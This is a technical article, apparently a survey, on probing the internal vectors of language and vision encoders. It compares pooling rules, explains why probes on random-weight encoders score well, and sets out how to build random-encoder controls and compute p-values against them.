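| ELECTRA | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.819 | 0.774 | 0.615 |

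Mean pooling is ahead in every row, by 0.008 to 0.328. A random token usually does much worse, but comes surprisingly close on some tasks. For multilingual BERT, it scores 0.844 on tense, against 0.885 for mean pooling, and 0.786 on bigram shift, against 0.841. In bigram shift, the random token will rarely be one of the swapped words, so the swap must leave traces in the vectors of other words too. The gap is wider on object number, where the random token scores 0.660 against 0.791.

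In XLM-RoBERTa, a random token scores well above [CLS], probably because many of the [CLS] probes settled on a single answer. The scores behave like F1 scores averaged over the classes. With two equally common classes, a probe that always gives the same answer gets 0.333 on that measure, and random guessing gets about 0.5. Many of XLM-RoBERTa's [CLS] scores lie between 0.333 and 0.336, and the random token's average of 0.521 on morphology is not much better than guessing. The sentence-length task seems to have failed in the same way for every encoder and pooling rule, since all twelve scores are 0.048, which is what a constant answer gets with six equally common classes.

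A failed probe does not mean an empty vector. XLM-RoBERTa's [CLS] vector scores 0.860 on tense, just behind the average at 0.873.

On discourse and reasoning tasks, the three pooling rules have similar average scores, and the study suggests that most results are near the baseline. Many of these tasks have identical scores under all three rules, even when the scores are high. They probably concern particular words or spans, so how the sentence is pooled would make no difference.

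### Whether the vectors hold the same information

Vectors that point in similar directions do not always give similar probe scores. The same study compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In ELECTRA, the average is nearly at right angles to [CLS] and very close in direction to a random token, but in the table the average scores about the same as [CLS] and far above the random token. The cosine weights every dimension equally, whereas a probe can rely on the few that matter for its task.

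The researchers then asked whether the three kinds of vector store information in the same way. They used 4,004 artificial English sentences with 14 patterns of noun, prepositional and verb phrases. A small network had to compress a sentence vector to five numbers and use them to identify another sentence with the same pattern among seven with different ones. They trained this network on one kind of vector and tested it on all three. The cross-testing results for multilingual BERT, in F1 scores averaged over three runs, include these:

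| Trained on | Tested on [CLS] | Tested on mean | Tested on random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| Mean | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The network trained on averages performs perfectly when tested on [CLS] vectors, better than the network trained on [CLS] vectors. The [CLS] vectors therefore contain everything this task needs, but they are harder to learn from, and the results of training on them vary more from run to run. ELECTRA and XLM-RoBERTa show the same pattern, but the method fails on DeBERTa with every kind of vector. The sentences are artificial and use only a few structures, so natural text may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a lower [CLS] score need not mean that the [CLS] vector holds less information.

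### When the CLS vector catches up

Some researchers train an encoder further so that one vector describes the whole sentence. Wu and Zhao (2022) did this with PaSeR, the method in *Sentence Representation Learning with Generative Objective rather than Contrastive Objective*. They copy a sentence and hide its most important phrases in the copy. BERT turns the original and the copy into one vector each, and a second network is trained to write out the hidden phrases using only a combination of the two vectors. The second network can succeed only if the vector of the full sentence contains those phrases. After training, they discard the second network and keep the encoder.

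Their main test measures how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors agrees with human ratings. The scores below are rank correlations multiplied by 100, averaged over seven datasets.

| Sentence vector | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT, [CLS] | 31.40 |
| BERT, mean of last layer | 52.57 |
| BERT, mean of first and last layers | 56.70 |
| GloVe word vectors | 61.32 |
| BERT after PaSeR training | 76.16 |

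Wu and Zhao considered both [CLS] and mean pooling for PaSeR, picked the rule that did best on the similarity tasks, and used [CLS] for most experiments. With the original BERT, [CLS] scored 21 points lower than mean pooling.

These scores come from using the vectors as they are, without training a probing classifier that could pick out the useful dimensions. This probably explains why BERT's [CLS] vector looks so much worse here than on the ten probing tasks, where Giorgi and colleagues found a gap of less than four points.

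In most of the results in this section, mean pooling tends to win when training worked mainly on individual tokens, and [CLS] catches up or wins when training forced the [CLS] vector to carry the kind of information the probe tests. The kind of information matters because BERT's [CLS] vector was trained on next-sentence prediction, which needs little grammar. When FlashHolmes tests next-sentence prediction itself, BERT's [CLS] vector scores 0.615, while the average scores only 0.429, the same as a random token. PaSeR training and fine-tuning on CoLA both train [CLS] on a new task, and its scores improve on related tasks.

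ELECTRA was trained to check individual tokens, with no sentence-level task, yet its [CLS] vector scores only a few points below the mean-pooled vector on morphology and syntax. Whether an encoder had a sentence-level training task is a useful guide to what to expect from it, but it doesn't replace running the probe with both pooling rules.

### Models without a CLS token

Most current language models are decoders, which read text from left to right and have no [CLS] token. Only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text, so one might expect last-token pooling to score best.

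*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), however, found that mean pooling did best when probes were used to judge the quality of answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions in mathematics and science, and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and fluency. The researchers then fed the questions and answers to small models and trained probes to predict the ratings from the small models' internal vectors. They compared the mean, the last token, the minimum and maximum in each dimension, and a combination of several of these.

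That comparison covers two small models, one set of mathematics problems and one quality: whether the answer includes the steps needed to check it. These steps are spread through an answer, so mean pooling may suit this quality better than others. However, Li and colleagues report that their best set-ups on other tasks most often combined mean pooling with logistic regression, which is a linear probe.

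### Choosing the best rule on the same data

Trying every available pooling rule and reporting the best score inflates the result if the same data is used both to choose the rule and to measure its accuracy. Each measured accuracy is partly luck, and the highest of several is likely to be one that chance raised.

Suppose five pooling rules each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent. On a test set of 200 sentences, the typical error in each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. If the five errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 83.3 per cent on average, although no rule is better than any other. With 100 candidates, the best will score about 87. Real candidates share the same sentences and often similar vectors, so their errors are not independent and the best score is inflated by less. The inflation also shrinks with larger test sets. With 10,000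 sentences, as in the standard tasks, the best of five gains only about half a point.

Probing studies often compare many candidates on small datasets. Li and colleagues usually had fewer than 100 examples per rating, but searched over five kinds of pooling, four kinds of classifier and combinations of up to five layers. That allows for about 100 candidates before counting each classifier's settings. They chose the candidate with the best cross-validated score. Cross-validation tests each part of the data with a probe trained on the other parts, so a probe can't score well just by memorising its training examples. But it doesn't correct for picking the highest of about 100 scores.

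The remedy is to pick the pooling rule on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another. The standard tasks make this easy because each has a separate set for choosing settings such as the pooling rule. With less data, a researcher can use nested cross-validation, in which the inner loop picks the rule using only the training part of each outer split, and the outer loop tests that choice on the part left out. The layer needs to be chosen the same way, since 12 layers and five pooling rules already give 60 candidates.

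## Why probes can succeed on an encoder with random weights

A probe on an encoder with random weights can score nearly as well as a probe on a trained one. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, trained probes to label each word's part of speech. The probes reached 93.7 per cent on an untrained network and 96.9 per cent on a similar network trained as a language model. Even without training, the network passes on a recognisable version of the input, and the probe can learn a great deal from its own labelled examples.

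### Random vectors still identify words

Before training, each word's embedding is a random vector. The vector contains no information about the word's meaning or grammar, but it is the same each time the word occurs and differs from every other word's vector, so a probe can use it to identify the word.

Random vectors with many dimensions make good identifiers because they are easy to tell apart. The cosine between two random d-dimensional vectors averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√d. This difference is about 0.71 in two dimensions, where two random vectors often point in similar directions, but only 0.036 in 768 dimensions, where almost any two are nearly at right angles.

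Suppose a probe must tell nouns from verbs, and its training data contains four words, ten times each.

| Word | Times a noun | Times a verb | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 0 | Noun |
| book | 9 | 1 | Noun |
| ate | 0 | 10 | Verb |
| smile | 4 | 6 | Verb |

Give each word a random vector e of length 1, let a positive score mean "noun", and set the probe's weights to

w = e_dog + e_book − e_ate − e_smile

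The score for "book" is w · e_book. The product of e_book with itself contributes 1, and the other three words contribute small cosines that typically add up to about √3 × 0.036, or 0.06. So "book" scores about 1, and by the same reasoning "smile" scores about −1. The probe gives every word its most common label, which is correct for 35 of the 40 examples, or 87.5 per cent. For a word outside the training data, such as "grin", the score is a sum of four small cosines, so the predicted label is no better than chance.

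A linear probe can store only a limited list this way. With 1,000 words, the small cosines in this recipe typically add up to 1.1, which is enough to obscure the signal. Training finds better weights than the recipe does, but a 1965 result by Thomas Cover implies that a two-class linear probe can usually fit arbitrary labels for only about 2d random vectors, or some 1,500 words here. Since the most common words make up a large share of any text, memorizing that many can still produce a good score. A probe with a hidden layer can store more.

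Zhang and Bowman used a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units and a corpus of about 50,000 newspaper sentences. The probe reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on parts of speech using untrained embeddings with no encoder layers above them. Always choosing a word's most common tag gets 89.9 per cent. Trained embeddings scored at most 90.6 per cent, so with this much data the untrained ones were about as useful.

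Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that probes on BERT and RoBERTa also rely on recalling labels from training. They took 17 datasets for labelling words and phrases, removed the test items that a probe could solve by such recall, and retested the probes. On a task of dividing sentences into short phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12 per cent of its original value on trained BERT and by 25 per cent on random BERT. For a probe with a hidden layer, the falls were 10 and 32 per cent. Accuracy fell more on the random encoders in 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra estimate that recall could solve 97 per cent of the part-of-speech items in the corpus that Zhang and Bowman used. That looks too high, given that the most-common-tag rule gets 89.9 per cent there, but the comparison between trained and random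 encoders does not depend on this estimate. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) directly measures a probe's ability to memorise by giving words random labels.

### How the input gets through random layers

Twelve layers of random weights might be expected to scramble the name tags beyond use. They mostly don't, thanks to residual connections, the additions in each layer that carry earlier vectors forward. If x is a token's vector and o is the output of attention, the residual sum is

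y = x + o

As long as o is small compared with x, the word stays recognisable.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, worked out the size of o for a random transformer with 768 dimensions and 12 heads, the same sizes as the smaller BERT. They drew the weights with a standard deviation σ of 0.02. The matches between queries and keys then vary so little that a typical attention weight is within about 9 per cent of an even share. Each head therefore computes something close to a plain average. If the n input vectors are independent and each number in them has a variance of 1, each number in o has a variance of

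d²σ⁴ / n = 0.094 / n

For a sentence of 20 tokens, that is about 0.005. BERT rescales its inputs to a variance of about 1 before the first layer, so with weights of this size a token's own vector would have about 200 times the variance of what attention adds to it. The feed-forward network then adds a random function of the same token's vector, which contributes no new information from other words.

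The small addition from attention does contain some context. In a random BERT, attention is nearly even, so it adds almost the same randomly transformed average of the whole sentence to every token. A probe can use this average to learn something about which words are present, but little about which ones are next to each other. Position is easier to recover because a random BERT still adds a position vector to each token, and these vectors distinguish positions even though they are random.

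When each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, a probe can recover position even without position vectors. The token at position m averages over only m tokens, so the variance of o falls along the text as 0.094/m. Chi and colleagues fed random vectors into a frozen random model of this kind and found that a probe could estimate each token's position, with better results from higher layers. Neighboring tokens also average over almost the same words. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that nearby tokens have similar vectors in these models even before training. Neither effect gives away position in BERT, because each of its tokens attends to the whole sentence.

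There is also a proof for left-to-right models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the weights are random, two different texts have zero probability of producing the same last-token vector, so the vector loses no information about the text. The squared distance between the two vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. The paper gives one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. The theorem does not establish how far apart the vectors are or whether a small probe could use the difference.

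Depth can make a random encoder harder to probe because its token vectors can grow more alike with each layer. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) shows that this happens rapidly in a stack of attention layers without residual connections. Residual connections prevent a complete collapse, a result that *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) makes precise. But *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) finds that the angles between tokens still shrink within a few layers unless each layer's output is scaled down. According to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), the vectors can be nearly identical after 12 layers, though very small initial weights avoid this in networks that, like BERT, rescale the vectors after each residual addition. A random encoder's score can therefore depend on how the researcher draws its weights.

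### Neighbouring words in an untrained LSTM

Zhang and Bowman's networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running vector. Each vector mixes the current word with nearby ones, so the probe gets some context even when the weights are random. They trained probes to predict parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. They did this with all the labelled sentences, 10 per cent of them and 1 per cent. The table gives accuracies for the first layer of an untrained LSTM and the best layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

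| Task | Probe training data | Untrained LSTM (%) | Language model (%) | Commonest tag per word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 93.7 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | All | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When trained on all the data, the probe on the untrained LSTM beats the most-common-tag rule by 14 points on supertags, so it must be using the context. When trained on 1 per cent of the data, it falls below that rule on both supertags and parts of speech. On parts of speech it also falls below a probe on the LSTM's own untrained embeddings, which scores 79.1. With so few examples, the traces of neighbouring words lower the probe's accuracy instead of raising it. The language model's lead over the untrained LSTM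 on parts of speech grows from 3 points with all the data to 20 with 1 per cent.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of training data memorises combinations of words together with their tags. The probe can only do this if it can identify the neighbouring words from the vectors, so they trained probes to predict the word a fixed distance away, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. The untrained LSTMs beat every trained network on this test. Trained networks do better on tagging even though neighbouring words are harder to identify from their vectors, which is good evidence that their higher tagging scores come from more than memorised combinations.

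Training can also discard useful information. When the probes were trained on all their data, the untrained LSTM beat every autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) on both tasks.

Training the probe on less data does not always reveal a benefit of pretraining. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained and random versions of models for EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. Cutting the labels to 10 per cent noticeably improved the pretrained model's results relative to the random one's in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and in three of those five the pretrained model still wasn't ahead. Random weights often matched pretrained ones with the full data too, so these models may have learned little that a probe on frozen vectors could use.

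### Enough random features fit almost any smooth target

A probe can succeed by memorising words when the test data repeats words from the training data. Random layers can also help a linear probe on inputs that were not in its training data, because they supply nonlinear combinations of the input that the probe can use.

Take the earlier example of a property that holds exactly when two numbers, a and b, have the same sign. No weighted sum of a and b can detect it. But |a + b| − |a − b| is positive when the signs match and negative when they differ. A linear probe can compute this from four simple features:

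max(0, a + b), max(0, −a − b), max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a)

A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly these four features, but a wide one contains many that are close to them, and the probe only has to learn suitable weights.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result, which follows from older work on random features. Let ψ_ω(x) be a feature of the input x with random settings ω, and let the encoder consist of d such features:

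f(x) = (ψ_ω₁(x), …, ψ_ω_d(x)) / √d

The probe must predict k properties of the input, z(x). Suppose no feature is ever larger than K, and each property is smooth enough that its complexity is at most R. Here complexity means the property's norm in the space of functions that these features can build. Choose an acceptable error ε and an acceptable chance of failure δ. If

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a table of weights W for which the average of ‖Wf(x) − z(x)‖² is at most ε. In words, a wide enough set of random features almost certainly allows an accurate linear probe for any sufficiently smooth property.

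The proof works by writing each property as a weighted average over all possible random features. An encoder's d random features are a sample of these, and the squared error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For one property with K = R = 1, 2,000 features are enough for an error of 0.01 with a 5 per cent chance of failure.

A random encoder can still fall short in two ways under the proposition. A complicated property can have a very large R, in which case 768 features may be far too few. The proposition also guarantees only that good weights exist, not that training the probe on the available labelled examples can find them. Training the encoder may make good weights much easier to find, which would fit the widening gap in Zhang and Bowman's results.

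Kutluozen and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation. They drew pairs of numbers at random, turned each pair into 256 numbers with a fixed random map, and fed these to a small network. They left one version of the network with random weights and trained the others to output the original pair. They scored a linear probe by R², the share of the variance in the pair that it explains. On the random network, R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide, so the probe did as well as it did on a trained network.

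What did differ was the reverse measure. It asks how much of the variance in the features the two original numbers explain:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − (Vz + μ)‖² / E‖f − E f‖²

where E means the average over inputs, and V and μ are the best weights and constants for predicting f from z. On the random network the reverse measure levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024 it was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, although the ordinary probe score was 1.000 in both cases. A property can be perfectly readable and still account for little of what the vectors contain. For instance, if two of 768 equally variable numbers are the properties themselves and the rest are unrelated, a linear probe is perfect and the reverse measure is 2/768, or 0.003.

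### Random vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then compared six pretrained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens, with random versions of the same architectures. They drew scenes with four people and two animals and used a linear probe to estimate 12 positions. On DINOv3-B/16, whose [CLS] vector has 768 numbers, the probe's R² was 0.91 after pretraining and 0.66 with random weights. Across the six models, R² ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 after pretraining and from 0.45 to 0.74 with random weights. So at realistic sizes, a probe can estimate positions fairly well from random features, but these features don't catch up as they do in the simulation. This gap may not hold for other architectures. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 0.95 with random weights and 0.93 after pretraining.

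The random score also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. With a fixed penalty on large probe weights, random DINOv3 scored only 0.33. Its features vary much less than those of the pretrained model, so the probe needs larger weights, which incur a larger penalty. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the random score to 0.66 and hardly changed the pretrained score.

The random model did worst on small details. Under the fixed penalty, its R² was 0.41 for the people and 0.17 for the smaller animals, against 0.89 and 0.87 after pretraining. On an earlier set of cartoon faces, it matched the pretrained model on the position, size and skin colour of the face. Moving a whole face changes many pixels, so almost any function of the pixels will change too. The random model scored at most 0.23 on eye colour and the geometry of the eyes and mouth, while the pretrained model scored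 between 0.67 and 0.99.

The reverse measure clearly separated trained from random models in the drawn scenes, where DINOv3 scored 0.19 with trained weights and 0.02 with random ones. It failed on 3D Shapes, a dataset of single objects against plain backgrounds. The random model scored 0.67 and the pretrained one 0.11, although the probe predicted the properties equally well from both. Properties such as colour and size account for most of the pixel variation in this dataset, so a network whose output stays close to its input scores highly. A high reverse score therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything, although a low one does show that the chosen properties don't dominate the vectors.

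The researchers also trained probes on averaged patch vectors in one drawing style and tested them in another. The average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for pretrained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the version with random weights. The pretrained model's advantage therefore seems to persist outside the style on which the probe was trained. The study did not test text encoders.

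### Random encoders built on trained word vectors

A block-random encoder is a transformer or LSTM with trained token embeddings and random weights in the layers above. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) built one from ELMo, an LSTM language model, by replacing all the weights above its word layer with random ones.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used the same idea to ask how much sentence encoders gain from training. Conneau and colleagues had already reported strong results from untrained LSTMs. Wieting and Kiela took 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and built three random encoders, each of which turns a sentence into 4,096 numbers:

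- A random projection multiplies each word vector by a table of random numbers and then pools the results.
- A random LSTM reads the word vectors in both directions before pooling.
- An echo state network is a simpler recurrent network, with random weights scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades.

They compared these with two trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent was trained on pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether one implies the other. SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict the sentences before and after a given one. They then fitted a linear classifier or regression to the frozen vectors for each of ten tasks, including sentiment, question type and sentence similarity.

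On average, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder for each task, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. Choosing the best random encoder separately for each task somewhat favors the random encoders. SkipThought also used older word vectors, and its deficit comes from two tasks. On the other eight, it beat the best random encoder by about 0.7 points on average.

Replacing the GloVe vectors with random ones lowered scores by 5.4 points on average, about three times the gain from training InferSent's encoder. Most of the information these encoders provided for the ten tasks was already in the word vectors.

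Wider representations also scored higher on average. Across the ten tasks, pooling the 300-dimensional vectors averaged 79.9, the random projection to 4,096 dimensions 81.8 and the echo state network 82.7. With 24,576 dimensions, the echo state network averaged 83.9, close to InferSent's 84.5 at 4,096. The wider network did slightly worse than the narrower one on one of the similarity tasks.

Extra dimensions can't add anything by themselves if every step is linear. If A is the random table and h the average word vector, a linear probe on Ah computes

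w · (Ah) = (Aᵀw) · h

which is just another linear probe on h. The new information has to come from a nonlinear step, such as taking the maximum over words or setting negative values to zero, and Wieting and Kiela's projection allowed both. This is the random-features effect again, with trained word vectors as the input.

### Which tasks should show a gap

An encoder with random weights can preserve information about words, their positions and some of their context, and can combine this information in many ways. It can't make "grin" resemble "smile", pick out the subject of a sentence, or reflect which words normally go together. A probe has to get this information from trained word vectors or from its own training examples. The difference in probe accuracy between trained and random encoders should therefore be small when individual words are enough to predict the label, and larger when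 the label depends on word order or on how words relate.

Wieting and Kiela's results on the ten standard probing tasks broadly follow this pattern. All the encoders in the table use trained word vectors, and the figures are percentage accuracies.

| Task | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
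| Word content | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tree depth | 33.0 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| Top constituents | 71.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Bigram shift | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Tense | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Subject number | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Object number | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Odd man out | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
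| Coordination inversion | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

The random projection beats both trained encoders on word content. The better of the two trained encoders leads the best random one by 2 to 4 points on tense and grammatical number. The lead is widest, at about 5 to 7 points, on bigram shift, top constituents, coordination inversion and odd man out. All three random encoders are at chance on odd man out, which tests whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another, because their vectors can encode the new word without encoding that it is out of place.

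Training an encoder helps on a probing task only if it teaches something relevant to that task. The echo state network beats InferSent on bigram shift by more than five points, perhaps because InferSent could learn to compare sentences without relying much on word order.

The small gap on tense might well be larger for an encoder that is random throughout. The test sentences have different main verbs from the training sentences, and random embeddings don't capture the similarity between "grinned" and "smiled", so the probe would have to rely on other words in the sentence.

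Trained similarities between words matter in large language models too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests for 175 features in the individual dimensions of three language models and of random copies. The average detection score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in the random ones. In the random copies, 11 features passed the threshold of 0.75 in Mistral and none did in Qwen or Gemma. The paper attributes the random models' remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings that the random layers preserve.

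## How to build a random control and test against it

A researcher builds a random control by repeating the probing experiment on an encoder that lacks some or all of the original's training. The researcher chooses which trained weights to keep, how to draw the others at random and how many random encoders to make. Each choice affects how to interpret the gap between the original encoder's score and the control's.

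### Versions of the control

| Control | What stays trained | What a higher score on the original encoder suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random encoder | No weights | Training helped somewhere in the encoder |
| Block-random encoder | The encoder's own token embeddings | Training the layers helped |
| Random encoder fed pretrained word vectors | Word vectors from another model, such as GloVe | The encoder offers more than good word vectors mixed at random |
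| Random rotation of the vectors | Everything, but with the dimensions mixed together | The result depends on individual dimensions |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the encoder had learned by that point | Later training helped |

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can affect the score of even a fully random encoder. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested untrained GPT-2 models on Zorro, a grammar benchmark where guessing gets 50 per cent. The models scored 46.1 per cent with one training corpus's tokenizer and 54.8 per cent with another's. A control should therefore use the same tokenizer as the trained encoder.

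Researchers fill the upper layers of block-random encoders in different ways. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) fills ELMo's with random orthonormal matrices, which change a vector's direction but not its length.

Rotating the final vectors is a different procedure, and it is no use as a control for a linear probe. If Q is a random rotation, then

w · (Qh) = (Qᵀw) · h

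so a probe with weights w on the rotated vectors gives the same scores as a probe with weights Qᵀw on the originals. The two sets of weights also have the same length, so the usual penalty on large weights doesn't separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can absorb the rotation in its first table of weights. Rotation is better suited to claims about single dimensions, such as those in *The Signs Were Always There*, because it spreads each dimension's content over all the others.

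Probing checkpoints from different stages of training shows when a property becomes easy to predict. *Probing Across Time* (2021) did this for RoBERTa's pretraining. It also trained linear classifiers on GloVe vectors and on a fixed random vector for each word. Some developers also publish the weights from before the first training step, which are the trained model's actual starting point but only one random draw.

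Some studies generate random vectors without using an encoder. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) replaced 5,088 BERT token vectors with noise of matching variance and trained the same classifier on the same labels. The noise has no connection to the text, so two occurrences of the same word get unrelated vectors, and beating this baseline means little more than beating chance. A random encoder is much harder to beat because its vectors still identify words.

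### Dividing a score between embeddings and layers

Running both the fully random and the block-random control allows a researcher to split the trained-minus-random gap in two:

trained − random = (trained − block-random) + (block-random − random)

The first bracket is the part attributed to the layers, and the second is the part attributed to the embeddings. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) supplies the numbers, which are average accuracies in per cent for 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task is to predict a grammatical property of one word in a sentence, such as the case of a noun.

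| Encoder | Majority vote | Fully random | Block-random | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 41.0 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 90.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 41.0 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 91.8 |

For multilingual BERT, the layers account for 16.9 points of the 23.4-point gap and the embeddings for 6.5. For XLM-RoBERTa, the layers account for 17.1 of 21.7 points and the embeddings for 4.6. The fully random encoders already score 26 and 29 points above the majority vote.

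The sum is always correct, but the division of credit is less certain. A probe on the trained embeddings alone, with no layers above them, scores about 80 per cent for multilingual BERT and 82.2 for XLM-RoBERTa. Both figures are higher than the block-random scores, so adding random layers made the probe worse. The trained layers add only about 10 points to the embeddings-only score in each model. Part of the first bracket therefore comes from the damage that random layers do.

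That damage may not mean that information was lost. The study's standard probe takes a learned weighted sum of the embeddings and all 12 layers. If the study also used this probe on the block-random encoders, the probe could have scored about 80 by ignoring the random layers, but it evidently didn't learn to do so from 2,000 training examples per task. A researcher who wants to attribute a model's performance to its layers should report the embeddings-only score alongside the block-random one.

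*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) varied the embeddings instead. It trained sentence encoders on the inference task MNLI, starting some with pretrained word embeddings and others with random ones. Training updated the random embeddings along with the layers, but probe accuracy was still much lower for every model that started with them. Much of what the probes found therefore came from the pretrained embeddings and not from training on MNLI.

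The multilingual study rejected random encoders as baselines because probes on them work differently from probes on trained encoders, which could make the comparison misleading. Masking the neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed the accuracy of probes on random encoders by less than one point, which means that these probes relied almost entirely on recognising words. A random baseline is still useful, because it shows how well a probe can do without a trained encoder. If recognising words is enough to reach 70 per cent, a trained encoder's score of 70 is no evidence that it has learned grammar.

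### Matching the control to the trained run

The scale of the random weights affects how the encoder mixes tokens. In Chi and colleagues' formula, doubling the standard deviation of the weights makes the variance that attention adds to a token's vector 16 times larger. If the trained weights are more spread out than the initial ones, a standard random encoder differs from the trained one both in what it has learned and in how strongly it mixes tokens.

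In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) redrew every weight matrix of the Pythia language models from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. They did this with and without replacing the embeddings, and also tested the models at initialisation, using the published weights from before training. They were studying sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few active features. On standard measures of autoencoder quality, the redrawn models resembled the trained ones more closely than the models at initialisation did, especially in the size of the vectors in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights explains this.

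A comparison with standard initial weights therefore shows the overall effect of training, including its effect on scale. Redrawn weights keep the scale that training produced, so comparing against them shows whether the particular arrangement of the weights matters.

The shape of the distribution can also matter. Wieting and Kiela drew random word vectors in several ways, pooled them and trained a classifier to identify question types. The classifier scored 70.6 per cent with vectors from a normal distribution and 59.2 per cent with orthogonal ones. A researcher who tried only the orthogonal vectors would have overstated the benefit of training the vectors by 11 points.

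Random weights are a poor control for some statistics at any sensible scale. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rejects them for a gradient-based measure because gradients are orders of magnitude larger in a random network. It instead compares the result with random directions in the trained network. This objection doesn't apply directly to a probe on frozen vectors, because the probe doesn't use the encoder's gradients.

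The researcher should run the same search over penalties and training lengths for every encoder, though the search may choose different settings for each. In the vision experiments of Kutluozen and colleagues, tuning the penalty doubled the random model's score, so a penalty that suits the trained encoder can make a random one look much worse than it is. If the trained encoder's score is its best across several layers, each random encoder's score should also be its best across those layers.

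The random control has to use the same pooling rule as the trained model because pooling can reveal information by itself. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) used untrained versions of GPT-2 XL to predict people's brain responses to sentences in short passages. The researchers added up the token vectors of each sentence. GPT-2's untrained position vectors made the sums similar for sentences at the same place in a passage. Two simple features, the sentence's length and its place in the passage, predicted the responses better than any model that included the untrained network. Comparing these sums with, say, the last-token vectors of a trained GPT-2 would mix the effect of training with the effect of pooling.

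### From one random encoder to a p-value

The score from a single random encoder may be unusually high or low. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, scores from two draws of the same random EEG model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Studies still often make only one draw. For example, *The Signs Were Always There* used one random seed for its control.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose a formal test based on many draws. The title refers to a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that methods for explaining neural networks have the same weakness, since probes and other tools produce plausible findings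 on networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against an alternative such as random computation.

For a probe, the test works as follows. The researcher measures the accuracy on the trained encoder, T_obs, then builds B random encoders and runs the whole probing procedure on each of them. If b of the random encoders score at least as high as T_obs, the p-value is

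p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Suppose B is 100 and three random encoders match or beat the trained one. Then p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

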